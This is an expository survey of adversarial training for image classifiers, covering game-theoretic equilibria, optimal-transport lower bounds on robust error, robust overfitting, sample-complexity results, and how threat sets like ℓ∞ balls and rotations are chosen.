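Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the trainer choose a probability distribution over parameters and the adversary choose a perturbed version of the data distribution. They prove that the duality gap is then always zero, meaning that the smallest worst-case risk a randomized classifier can achieve equals the largest risk an adversary can guarantee without knowing the classifier. An equilibrium exists if some distribution over parameters attains the minimum.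 That condition can fail. For example, a linear classifier on separable data can keep lowering its worst-case logistic loss by scaling up its weights.

The argument for random classifiers predates this work. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) justifies randomization in a game whose payoffs need not sum to zero, and gives an efficient way to compute an exact equilibrium for a discrete model.

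With cross-entropy, though, a trainer can often get the benefit of randomizing over networks without random draws. Suppose two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Choosing one at random gives an average loss of 1.20, while averaging their probabilities gives 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Because cross-entropy is convex in the probability, averaging never gives a higher loss than choosing at random. Randomization therefore helps only if the averaged model is outside the family the trainer can choose from, as it generally is for a network of fixed size.

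### Moving the data distribution

Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another, given a cost for moving each unit of mass. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest distance ε such that one can turn the first into the second without moving any mass farther than ε. An adversary who changes every input by at most ε thus chooses a distribution Q within an ∞-Wasserstein ball around the data. With labels held fixed, and under mild conditions on the loss,

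E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = max over Q in the ball of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ]

On the right, Nature chooses a distribution Q, as in Wald's rule, but Q must be within reach of the real data. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, write the same constraint as a transport cost that is 0 for moving an input up to distance ε and infinite for moving it farther or changing its label. Since mass at one input can split between several destinations, Q can already represent a randomized attack.

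For every Q in the ball, the error of the best classifier on Q is a lower bound on the error of any classifier under attack. The adversary raises this bound by moving inputs of different classes to the same point. Take ε = 0.5 and six equally likely inputs, with the negative class at 0, 1 and 5 and the positive class at 1.8, 4.2 and 9. The inputs at 1 and 1.8 are less than 2ε apart, so the adversary can move both to 1.4, where any deterministic classifier gets one of them wrong. The same holds for 4.2 and 5, so no classifier can have an adversarial error below 2/6. A classifier that predicts positive above 2.6 and negative below it attains this bound.

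Pydi and Jog gave the general formula for the lowest possible adversarial error when two classes are equally common. The error is (1 − T)/2, where T is the smallest share of one class left over after pairing its inputs with inputs of the other class at most 2ε away. In the example, T is 1/3. The adversarial total variation expresses the same minimum error in terms of the classifier's boundary.

### Lower bounds for several classes

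With three classes, pairing is no longer enough and randomization can matter. If three inputs, one from each class, sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1.9 and the ℓ2 budget is 1, each pair of perturbation discs overlaps, but the three discs have no point in common. A deterministic classifier must give each overlap a single label, so it can protect only one input and errs on the other two. A randomized classifier can limit the expected error to one half by choosing between the two possible labels with equal probability in each overlap. The adversary can force an error of one half by sending half of each input's mass to each of its two overlaps.

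If the sides have length 1.7, the adversary can move all three inputs to the centre, and no classifier can have an expected error below two thirds. ℓ∞ balls differ from discs because they are boxes, and boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common point.

Let gᵢ be the smallest probability the classifier gives to the correct label of input i anywhere in its ball. If the balls of several inputs from different classes share a point, their gᵢ must add up to at most 1, because the probabilities at that point do. The lowest average error is 1 minus the largest average of the gᵢ that satisfies every such constraint, which is a linear program for finite data. In the larger triangle only pairs of inputs constrain each other, so every gᵢ can be 1/2, while in the smaller triangle all three balls share a point, so the three gᵢ sum to at most 1.

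García Trillos and García Trillos extend earlier results of this kind from the error count to other losses, including cross-entropy. With a hard budget, their general formula reduces to the same constraints on the gᵢ, but the trainer minimizes the average of −ln gᵢ instead of maximizing the average of gᵢ. They connect the resulting problems to α-fair packing, the problem of sharing limited capacity fairly.

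With ε = 0.5 and three equally likely inputs at 0 (positive), 0.8 (negative) and 1.6 (positive), the lowest possible adversarial error is 1/3. A classifier reaches it when gᵢ, the worst-case probability it gives the correct label of input i, is 1, 0 and 1, but its cross-entropy is then infinite. The lowest worst-case cross-entropy averages 0.64, with gᵢ of 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The error bound alone implies only that the average gᵢ is at most 2/3 and the cross-entropy is at least −ln(2/3), or 0.41. The direct bound of 0.64 is sharper, and no network of any size can go below it on these inputs.

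The number of constraints grows quickly with the number of classes. Restricting the calculation to small groups of classes keeps the bound valid but may loosen it. In the smaller triangle, using only pairs gives a bound of 1/2 instead of 2/3. The bound is zero whenever inputs of different classes all lie more than 2ε apart, however badly networks perform. Mądry and colleagues' wide network fitted nearly all of its attacked CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that few of those images conflict at ε = 8/255.

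Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study the same game over distributions, in which the classifier may be any function. They prove that a robust classifier and an optimal attack exist under mild conditions on the transport cost. They also prove that the pair computed from a sample approaches the pair for the full distribution as the sample grows. A hard budget can disturb this stability. In one of their illustrations, the budget is just large enough for the attack to move three classes to a common point. After an arbitrarily small shift, one class can no longer reach that point, and the lowest possible error drops from 2/3 to 1/3 if the classes are equally common.

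### A transport penalty in place of the ball

Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi replaced the jump from zero to infinite cost with a cost that grows with distance. Their adversary may move the data anywhere but, in the squared-distance version, pays γ times the average squared distance moved. The cost of moving one input doesn't depend on the others, so the inner problem separates into one problem per input:

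max over δ of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − γ‖δ‖₂² ]

The penalized MNIST objective in the convergence research has this form, and the same condition makes it strongly concave. If the loss curves upwards by at most H in any direction, γ must be above H/2, because the penalty curves downwards by 2γ. For example, the loss 1 + sin(2δ) has infinitely many peaks and a curvature of at most 4, but with γ = 3 the penalized loss has a single peak at δ ≈ 0.28.

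The large penalty also keeps the changes to the input small. At the maximizer, the slope of the loss equals 2γ times the length of the change. If the slope is at most G, the adversary moves an input by at most G/(2γ), which is less than G/H in the range of γ that guarantees concavity. In the example the limit is 1/3, while the nearest peak of the unpenalized loss is at 0.79. Sinha and colleagues accordingly claimed moderate robustness, and only for smooth losses.

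Their formulation gives a guarantee over distributions. If the average squared distance moved is at most ρ², the average loss is at most the average penalized maximum plus γρ². This guarantee covers more than perturbations within an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ around each input. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary could move every image by 0.1, or move 1% of the images by 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

### Alternating best replies need not converge

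Even when a saddle point exists, players who take turns replying to each other may never reach it. Balcan and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier trained with hinge loss and a penalty on squared weights. Each feature has mean μ in one class and −μ in the other, and the features are independent given the label. They call a feature non-robust if |μ| is at most ε, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse its relation to the label.

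Suppose a feature has mean 0.01 in the positive class, ε is 0.02 and the current weight is positive. The worst attack shifts the mean to −0.01. A classifier trained to completion on the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight or none. If the weight is negative, the attack shifts the mean the other way, to 0.03, and retraining makes the weight zero or positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features, each with a mean below ε/2, and the weight penalty is large enough.

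The game nevertheless has a saddle point, and every saddle point has the same classifier, which gives each non-robust feature zero weight. The adversary's strategy there is less extreme than the one in the cycle. It shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, so the feature's average no longer depends on the label. When a feature has zero weight, shifting it doesn't change the loss, but only this shift gives the trainer no reason to use the feature again.

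Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training with minimizing the exact worst-case loss, which is possible here because a formula gives the worst-case change. Their synthetic data had one feature that agreed with the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features with the means used above. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, while minimizing the worst-case loss directly reached 70% on both. The failure came from the alternation, since the min-max objective had a robust solution.

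The result applies less directly to PGD training, which takes one gradient step after each attack instead of retraining fully. For a linear model with no zero weights, one step on the attacked data uses the exact gradient of the worst-case loss, so alternating between attacks and single steps is the same as minimizing that loss directly by gradient descent. In an experiment on distinguishing the digits 0 and 1, the two methods had similar robust accuracy with one step per attack, but the alternating method's accuracy fell by about 10% with two steps and almost 20% with three. Balcan and colleagues leave neural networks, for which no formula gives the worst change to an input, to future work.

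### Maximizing cross-entropy is not maximizing errors

So far the two players have shared one loss. Cross-entropy suits the trainer, but an attacker wants errors, and with more than two classes the two goals can conflict. Cevher's lecture slides show a pair of outputs for four classes, of which the first is correct. Suppose the adversary can reach either of them:

| Output probabilities | Prediction | Cross-entropy | Highest wrong score minus correct score |
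|---|---|---|---|
| (.49, .51, 0, 0) | Wrong | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| (.26, .24, .25, .25) | Right | 1.35 | −0.04 |

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can miss an error by picking a correct prediction with a higher loss. With K classes, a correct prediction can have a loss of almost ln K (2.30 for ten classes), while an error can have a loss barely above ln 2 (0.69). This can't happen with two classes, because both limits are then ln 2.

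The example comes from Robey, Latorre, Cevher and colleagues (2023), who also construct a linear classifier for which this happens. It gives an input (x₁, x₂) the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the first class is correct. The input is (0, −1) and the ℓ2 budget is 0.8. Within this budget, the change (0, 0.8) maximizes the cross-entropy. It lowers the correct score to 0.2, but the other two scores are 0, so the input is still classified correctly. The change (0.57, 0.57) gives scores of about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the input is misclassified, although the cross-entropy is lower (0.92 against 0.97).

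Robey and colleagues conclude that the surrogate loss removes all guarantees of robustness. That is too strong, because a worst-case cross-entropy below 0.69 still rules out every error. Their argument does show that above this threshold, the perturbation that exactly maximizes the loss can be classified correctly while another perturbation causes an error, and that training on the maximizer needn't correct that error.

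Their remedy gives each player its own objective. The trainer still minimizes cross-entropy, but at the change δ\* that maximizes the margin:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ\*, y) ], where δ\* maximizes z_j − z_y over δ in S and all wrong classes j

Here z_j and z_y are the scores of class j and the correct class on the changed input. This is the margin loss used in earlier attacks, so the attacker now tries to cause errors directly, and the game is no longer zero-sum. Like MultiTargeted, the method, called BETA, runs a separate attack toward each wrong class. It then trains on the change with the largest margin.

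BETA came close to AutoAttack when used to test trained networks. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, its estimates of robust accuracy were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster on average. But the targeted version of Auto-PGD, with the same number of steps as BETA, found at least as many errors on all nine.

Robey and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. In the table, robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any of their five test attacks. "Best" is the version of the network that did best on validation data, and "last" is the version at the end of training. The gradient counts follow from nine wrong classes and one parameter update.

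| Training | Gradients per image | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 46 | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 91 | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 181 | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA avoided most of the late-training decline known as robust overfitting. When both methods used ten steps, BETA led PGD by 4.7 points at the end of training but by only 0.7 points when the best version of each was compared, and it needed about eight times as much computation. PGD training with early stopping therefore gave most of the same benefit.

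The two-objective formulation's guarantee requires the exact largest margin, which is as hard to compute for a deep network as the other inner maxima. Danskin's theorem also no longer justifies treating δ\* as fixed in the training step, because δ\* maximizes the margin instead of the trainer's loss.

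## From training data to new data: statistical theory and robust overfitting

A small value of the min-max objective on a finite training sample guarantees robustness only at the training inputs. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network resisted the training attack on nearly all of its training images but on only half of the test images. On MNIST, however, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that the errors under attack on training and test digits stay close together.

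### A model in which robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues studied a distribution simple enough to count the examples that learning requires. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yμ + σz

Here μ is a fixed vector with d entries and length √d, so its entries are typically of size 1, and z is standard normal noise. The noise level σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). For large d, the noise in each entry is far larger than the signal, but a classifier can combine weak evidence from many entries.

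Without an attack, one training example can be enough to learn an accurate linear classifier. For example, when d = 10,000, the entries of μ are ±1, and σ = 5, the classifier can use yx from that example as its weights. The signed score of a new input then averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so errors are very rare.

An ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε lowers the signed score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights contain all the noise of the one example, and their absolute values sum to about 40,700, so a budget of 0.25 removes more than the whole score. Averaging yx over several examples reduces the noise in the weights:

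| Training examples | Average signed score | Reduction under attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,200 | about 50% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7,300 | about 7% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5,400 | below 0.1% |

With n examples, the noise left in each weight is σ/√n. This has to fall below roughly 1/ε, so n must be of order ε²σ², or ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice for a robust error of 1%, for budgets up to 1/4. With d = 10⁸ and σ = 50, the averaged classifier needs more than about 100 examples to withstand the same budget, but one is still enough without an attack.

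No other algorithm does much better. If the entries of μ are themselves random and n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, close to the one half achieved by a classifier that ignores its input. The proof uses one fixed perturbation per class. With so few examples, the best estimates of the entries of μ are all smaller than ε in magnitude, so the adversary can subtract the estimated vector from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Given the training sample, the two classes then have the same distribution. The factor log d appears because even the largest of the d estimates must be smaller than ε.

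The gap depends on the distribution. If σ is below about 1/ε, one example is enough even under attack. Schmidt and colleagues also analyse inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1, each only slightly correlated with the label. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to withstand an attack, but rounding each entry to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough if the classifier rounds its inputs first. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network learned similar thresholds, and adding a thresholding layer by hand greatly reduced the number of digits needed for robust training. The rates therefore can't be transferred to photographs, but they make it plausible, as Schmidt and colleagues suggest, that CIFAR-10 is too small to train a standard network robustly.

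### A class on which minimization fails at every sample size

More data does not always help if the trainer minimizes the worst-case training error. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves this with classes of small VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension ensures that minimizing the training error works, given enough examples.

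A small version of their construction has six inputs, all with label +1, whose threat sets don't overlap. Each classifier in the class outputs +1 everywhere except at two points, its flaws, which lie in the threat sets of two different inputs. The class has one classifier for each pair of inputs, and no two classifiers share a flaw. Suppose the data come from only four of the inputs, chosen at random, and the trainer sees two examples. One classifier is robust on all four inputs, because its flaws lie in the threat sets of the other two.

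The trainer can reach zero worst-case training error by choosing any classifier with no flaws near the two inputs in the sample. But every classifier gives every unaltered input the label +1, so the sample contains no information about which of the unseen inputs occur in the data. Two of the four unseen inputs do, so on average one of the chosen classifier's two flaws affects one of them, and the expected robust error is at least 1/4.

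The same argument works for a sample of m examples if there are 3m inputs and each classifier has m flaws. Montasser and colleagues combine the classes for all m into one class with a VC dimension of at most 1. No learner that must choose from this class succeeds, however large the sample.

A learner that may output a classifier outside the class can succeed easily. In the six-input example, it can take a majority vote of three classifiers. No two share a flaw, so at most one is wrong at any point and the vote is right everywhere.

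Montasser and colleagues prove that a majority vote of classifiers makes robust learning possible for every class of finite VC dimension and every threat set. Their learner minimizes the worst-case training error on many small subsets of the sample. It then uses boosting, which gives more weight to points that earlier classifiers got wrong, to choose classifiers whose majority vote is correct on every allowed version of every training input. The learner may need a sample size exponential in the VC dimension, though for linear classifiers the size grows only polynomially.

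The guarantee for plain minimization is much weaker, even when each input has a finite number k of allowed changes. The known bound on the number of samples it needs grows as k log k, while the bound for the vote grows only slightly faster than log k. For an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8, k can be as large as 17³⁰⁷², so the first bound is useless, but log k is only about 8,700.

Nobody has shown that trained networks behave like this artificial class. The voting learner isn't a practical alternative, because it needs exact worst-case minimization on each subset. But the theorem does rule out a general argument that solving the min-max problem on enough data produces a robust model, so making that claim for a neural network requires evidence about that network and its data.

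### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on new data, or at least don't get worse, as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the robust error of PGD-trained networks on new data can rise instead. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ε = 8/255 and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, by a factor of ten after epochs 100 and 150. The robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training error kept falling. The clean test error changed little, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

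They call the rise robust overfitting. It also occurred on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a network that other researchers had released, and they fluctuate much more than the other figures. Training against ℓ2 perturbations gave the same pattern, with smaller differences on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

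In robust overfitting, a network resists the attack on its training images but becomes less resistant to the same attack on new images, so no measurement on the training set can detect the problem. A weak training attack is not the cause. Robust overfitting therefore differs from catastrophic overfitting, which can be detected by running a stronger attack on the training images.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on held-out data. Choosing by test error would make the result look too good, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for validation. With an 18-layer network, the version selected this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with a low of 46.7% during training.

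Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. TRADES, a 2019 method that penalizes differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked inputs, had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, apparently a clear advance over PGD training. When Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training at its best point, the same architecture reached 42.3% under the same attack. The TRADES result also came from a network saved before training ended, and training to the end raised its robust error to 50.6%.

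They then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the 18-layer network. Cutout hides a random square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The last row adds 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier:

| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
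| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Only adding the extra images to early stopping clearly improved on early stopping alone. With the extra images, the final error varied by several points between epochs, which accounts for most of the difference between the two columns. Larger networks had lower robust test error at both the best point and the end of training, but the gap between those points remained.

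In these experiments, the later parameters solve the min-max training problem better, but the earlier ones are more robust on new images. Stopping before the objective is minimized is therefore part of why PGD training works on CIFAR-10, and the objective does not justify stopping early.

### Overconfidence and extra data

The cause of robust overfitting is still unsettled. In *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023) compared the best and last versions of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The last version classified nearly all of its attacked training images correctly, but its predictions on attacked test images were very different. The best version's predictions on attacked training and test images were much closer to each other.

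To test whether this confidence was harmful, they measured the variance of the class scores on attacked inputs. Before each attack, their method moves the weights in the direction that reduces this variance, so that the attack produces examples about which the network is less certain, and it then trains on those examples. Robustness improved with several kinds of adversarial training, and the late decline shrank. We would expect high confidence from any network that fits its attacked training data closely, so the comparison alone can't show that confidence causes the decline, but the training results are stronger evidence.

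Experiments with more data support the view that the sample is too small. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used 20 million images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic pictures. Robust accuracy peaked at around epoch 86 of 400 without the generated images and at the end of training with them, so stopping early then brought little benefit. Short training runs gave worse results because the network had not yet fitted the larger dataset. The network that led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table in April 2026 follows the same approach.

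### Directed attacks on small samples

With very little data, adversarial training can produce a less robust model than standard training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) show this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for directed attacks, which use their perturbation budget to remove the information that identifies the class, for example by covering part of an object.

In their linear model, the first entry of the input is 6 for the positive class and −6 for the negative class. The other 999 entries are standard normal noise. The adversary may change only the first entry, by less than 6, so a classifier that uses only the sign of that entry is always right.

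With 50 training examples, a linear classifier can also separate the classes by fitting the noise, with a margin of about √(999/50), or 4.5. The largest-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches, weights the signal and the fitted noise in proportion to the margin that each provides. A training adversary with a budget of 4.5 cuts the signal's margin from 6 to 1.5, so the classifier relies more on noise that is useless for new inputs. The approximate results, with a budget of 4.5 at test time as well, are:

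| Training | Weight on signal | Weight on noise | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 4.5 | 0% | 2% |
| Adversarial, budget 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2% | 31% |

Clarysse and colleagues prove that in this model the robust error always rises with the training budget when there are fewer examples than noise entries. The result also holds for small ℓ1 balls, because the worst-case ℓ1 perturbation then changes only the signal.

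They found the same effect in networks. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, the adversary could place a black 2 × 2 square anywhere in the image. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training when there were few images and a lower one when there were many. The square has only 961 possible positions in a 32 × 32 image, so they could test all of them and measure the robust error exactly. In a second set of experiments, the adversary could brighten or darken a bird pasted onto a background. Adversarial training raised the robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. With 20 images, it slightly reduced how often the adversary could change a prediction, but it raised the clean error by more. The harm persisted with early stopping.

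In the square-mask experiments, searching more thoroughly for the worst position during training made the network less robust. In the FGSM experiments, by contrast, a weak inner maximization caused the failure. The square-mask result shows that solving the training problem more exactly can make a network less robust to the attack it is trained to resist. It comes from small samples and visible changes, so it doesn't undermine PGD training with 50,000 images and a small ℓ∞ budget.

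### Estimating the lowest possible error

Researchers can also use a sample to estimate the lowest adversarial error that any classifier could achieve on the full distribution. In September 2026, Kim and Kwon proved central limit theorems for this estimate, which describe how it varies randomly between samples. They use the optimal transport form of the problem, in which the adversary incurs a penalty c(x, x′) for moving an input from x to x′ and the loss is one minus the probability of the correct label.

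For the best classifier f, define

g(x, y) = min over x′ of [ f_y(x′) + c(x, x′) ]

where f_y is the probability that f gives to the label y. The lowest achievable risk is then 1 minus the average of g. Kim and Kwon prove that the estimate from n examples varies around its own expected value approximately normally, with a variance equal to the variance of g divided by n. This is the variance that a plain average would have if the best classifier were fixed in advance. Refitting the classifier to each sample has no first-order effect on the variation, for much the same reason that Danskin's theorem can hold the maximizer fixed. If g had a standard deviation of 0.4, for instance, 10,000 examples would give a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

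On average, the estimate is lower than the true risk because it uses the classifier that is best for the sample at hand. In a second theorem, adding random noise with a smooth density, such as a Gaussian, to every input removes this bias. The resulting interval is centred on the true lowest risk, but only for the noisy data.

Both theorems assume a cost that grows smoothly and ever more steeply with distance, such as (distance/ε)^p with p > 1. This excludes the hard ε-ball used in most adversarial training, where a tiny shift in the data can make the risk jump. Both theorems also require the function g to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes with continuous, connected distributions, provided that the adversary's best attack leaves part of the data unmatched with the other class. For more than two classes, uniqueness remains an assumption.

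Their bound on the excess risk of the classifier fitted to the sample gives only a weak guarantee for images. For d input numbers, with d at least 3, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072. If the data lie close to a set of lower dimension k, the exponent is roughly −1/k instead, but even for k = 20, halving the bound takes about a million times as much data. The calculation covers all possible classifiers, so it does not reflect any advantage a particular network architecture may have on photographs.

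## Choosing the threat set

The min-max objective takes the threat set S as given, and a model that solves it perfectly may still fail on changes outside S. The benefit of worst-case training therefore depends on whether S contains the right changes. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that the accuracy of a network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 dropped sharply once the attack's budget slightly exceeded 0.3.

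### What a threat set must satisfy

The true label must stay the same throughout S, because the objective scores every changed input against the original label. S should also contain the changes that attackers make, since the guarantee covers only changes in S. Finally, the trainer must be able to search S well enough to approximate the maximum loss for every image in every training step. Researchers in robust optimization had already weighed realism against tractability when choosing uncertainty sets, but their problems had no label that an error in the data could change.

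These demands can conflict. Suppose the smallest change that turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 has size 5, while a harmless shift of the 3 to one side has size 8. Any ball large enough to include the shift also includes the 5, so training on it teaches the model to label that 5 as a 3.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies both kinds of error. A model is too sensitive if it changes its answer when the true label stays the same, and too invariant if it keeps its answer when the true label changes. The paper also proves that finding a distance that removes the conflict between these errors is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Such a distance would be aligned with human judgement, meaning that every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class.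 With an aligned distance and one labelled example per class, a classifier could label every input correctly by picking the nearest example.

### The ℓ∞ ball and its standard budgets

The ℓ∞ ball became standard largely because it is easy to work with. Projecting onto it only requires clipping each input value to its allowed range, and the perturbation that most increases a linearized loss has a one-line formula. If every point within ε of a labelled image has the same label, researchers can also score a model on any of those points without asking a person to label them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this label propagation. The paper, which Ian Goodfellow co-wrote, says that he and his 2014 co-authors meant the norm ball as a toy problem where evaluation was easy, and hoped that its solution would carry over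 to other problems.

Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture perceptual similarity between images and took the ℓ∞ ball as a natural starting point. They used ε = 0.3 for MNIST, close to the 0.25 of the early FGSM experiments, and ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale for CIFAR-10. They didn't base either number on measurements of human perception or attacker behaviour. As a share of the pixel range, the MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, because black-and-white digits stay readable under larger changes. Their public challenges then fixed both budgets, and RobustBench kept 8/255 for CIFAR-10. New defences had to use the same values to be comparable with published ones.

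The grey-image argument against the reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 also gives an upper limit of 0.5 for ε, because a perturbation of that size can turn any image uniformly grey. Some images stop matching their labels at a much smaller ε.

### Label changes inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within the standard MNIST budget that alter what people see. Their automated attack, which uses no model, takes a test digit, finds the image from another class that comes closest to it after a small rotation or shift, and uses that image to construct the change. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand in a program that enforced the budget.

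Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. Nobody disputed the labels of 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so the task was not confusing.

| ε | How the change was made | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
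| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

These shares are lower bounds on how many digits have a label-changing perturbation in the ball, since a more skilful editor might succeed on others. Each row uses only 50 to 100 images, so the 21% has a standard error of about four points. Even so, the objective's assumption that the label stays the same throughout the ball fails for a substantial share of digits at the budget researchers used for years.

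Robust training makes models worse on such images. Among the images at ε = 0.3 that people gave a new label, an ordinarily trained network predicted the new label on 33%, and a PGD-trained network on none. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the networks' predictions matched people's labels less often as the training budget rose. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

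The clearest case is a network certified to keep the correct original label on 87% of test digits under every change up to ε = 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees the original label even when a change has made that label wrong. If the hand-made examples are typical, at least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% of test digits have both a certificate and a change inside the ball that gives them a new label, so the network provably errs on that change.

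Training can reach such a state because the dataset contains few ambiguous digits that would contradict it. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned, and some simple features predict their labels better than they would for handwriting in general. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and an adversary with ε = 0.4 can't alter that number much. Rotating and shifting the training digits weakens these shortcuts. Networks trained that way agreed with people more often, but with large budgets they still did worse than an undefended network.

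For photographs, the evidence that a change within the budget can alter what people see comes from budgets above the usual ones. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class, and work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people who labelled CIFAR-10 images. Some defences aim for robustness at 32/255 on CIFAR-10, where a change can move an image most of the way from one class to another. The standard 8/255 is about a third of 25/255, so the problem may be minor there. For ℓ2 balls, the problem arises at smaller radii when the object is small. In one ImageNet photograph, a change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird plainly visible.

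### Rotations and translations

Norm balls also leave out changes that people barely notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values by large amounts, so the shifted picture is usually far outside the ball. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) uses a threat set of all rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10.

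This set has only three parameters, an angle and two shifts. No projection is necessary beyond keeping each parameter in its range, and one can search the whole set on a grid. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations per image. They compared this search with 200 steps of gradient ascent on the three parameters and with picking the worst of ten random transformations. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10:

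| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on random rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.7% | 85.9% |
| Worst of ten random | 20.1% | 79.9% |
| Grid search | 2.8% | 58.9% |

Gradient ascent, the strongest attack for norm balls on most networks, was the weakest for rotations and shifts. Plots of the loss against angle and shift show many local maxima with low values, and on MNIST they also show large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. PGD also found many separate maxima in the ℓ∞ ball, but their losses were similar, so it mattered little which one the attack reached.

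Random guessing works well because a large part of the set often fools the network. If a fifth of all transformations fool it on some image, ten random draws include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. This also explains why training on random transformations gives some protection, while training on random noise in the ℓ∞ ball, which rarely causes errors, gave almost none.

Training against the worst case helps more than training on random transformations. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. Accuracy under the grid search rose from 58.9% with random transformations to 69.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 32.9% to 52.8% on ImageNet. The min-max objective therefore works with a set very different from a norm ball, even with a crude approximation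 of the maximum.

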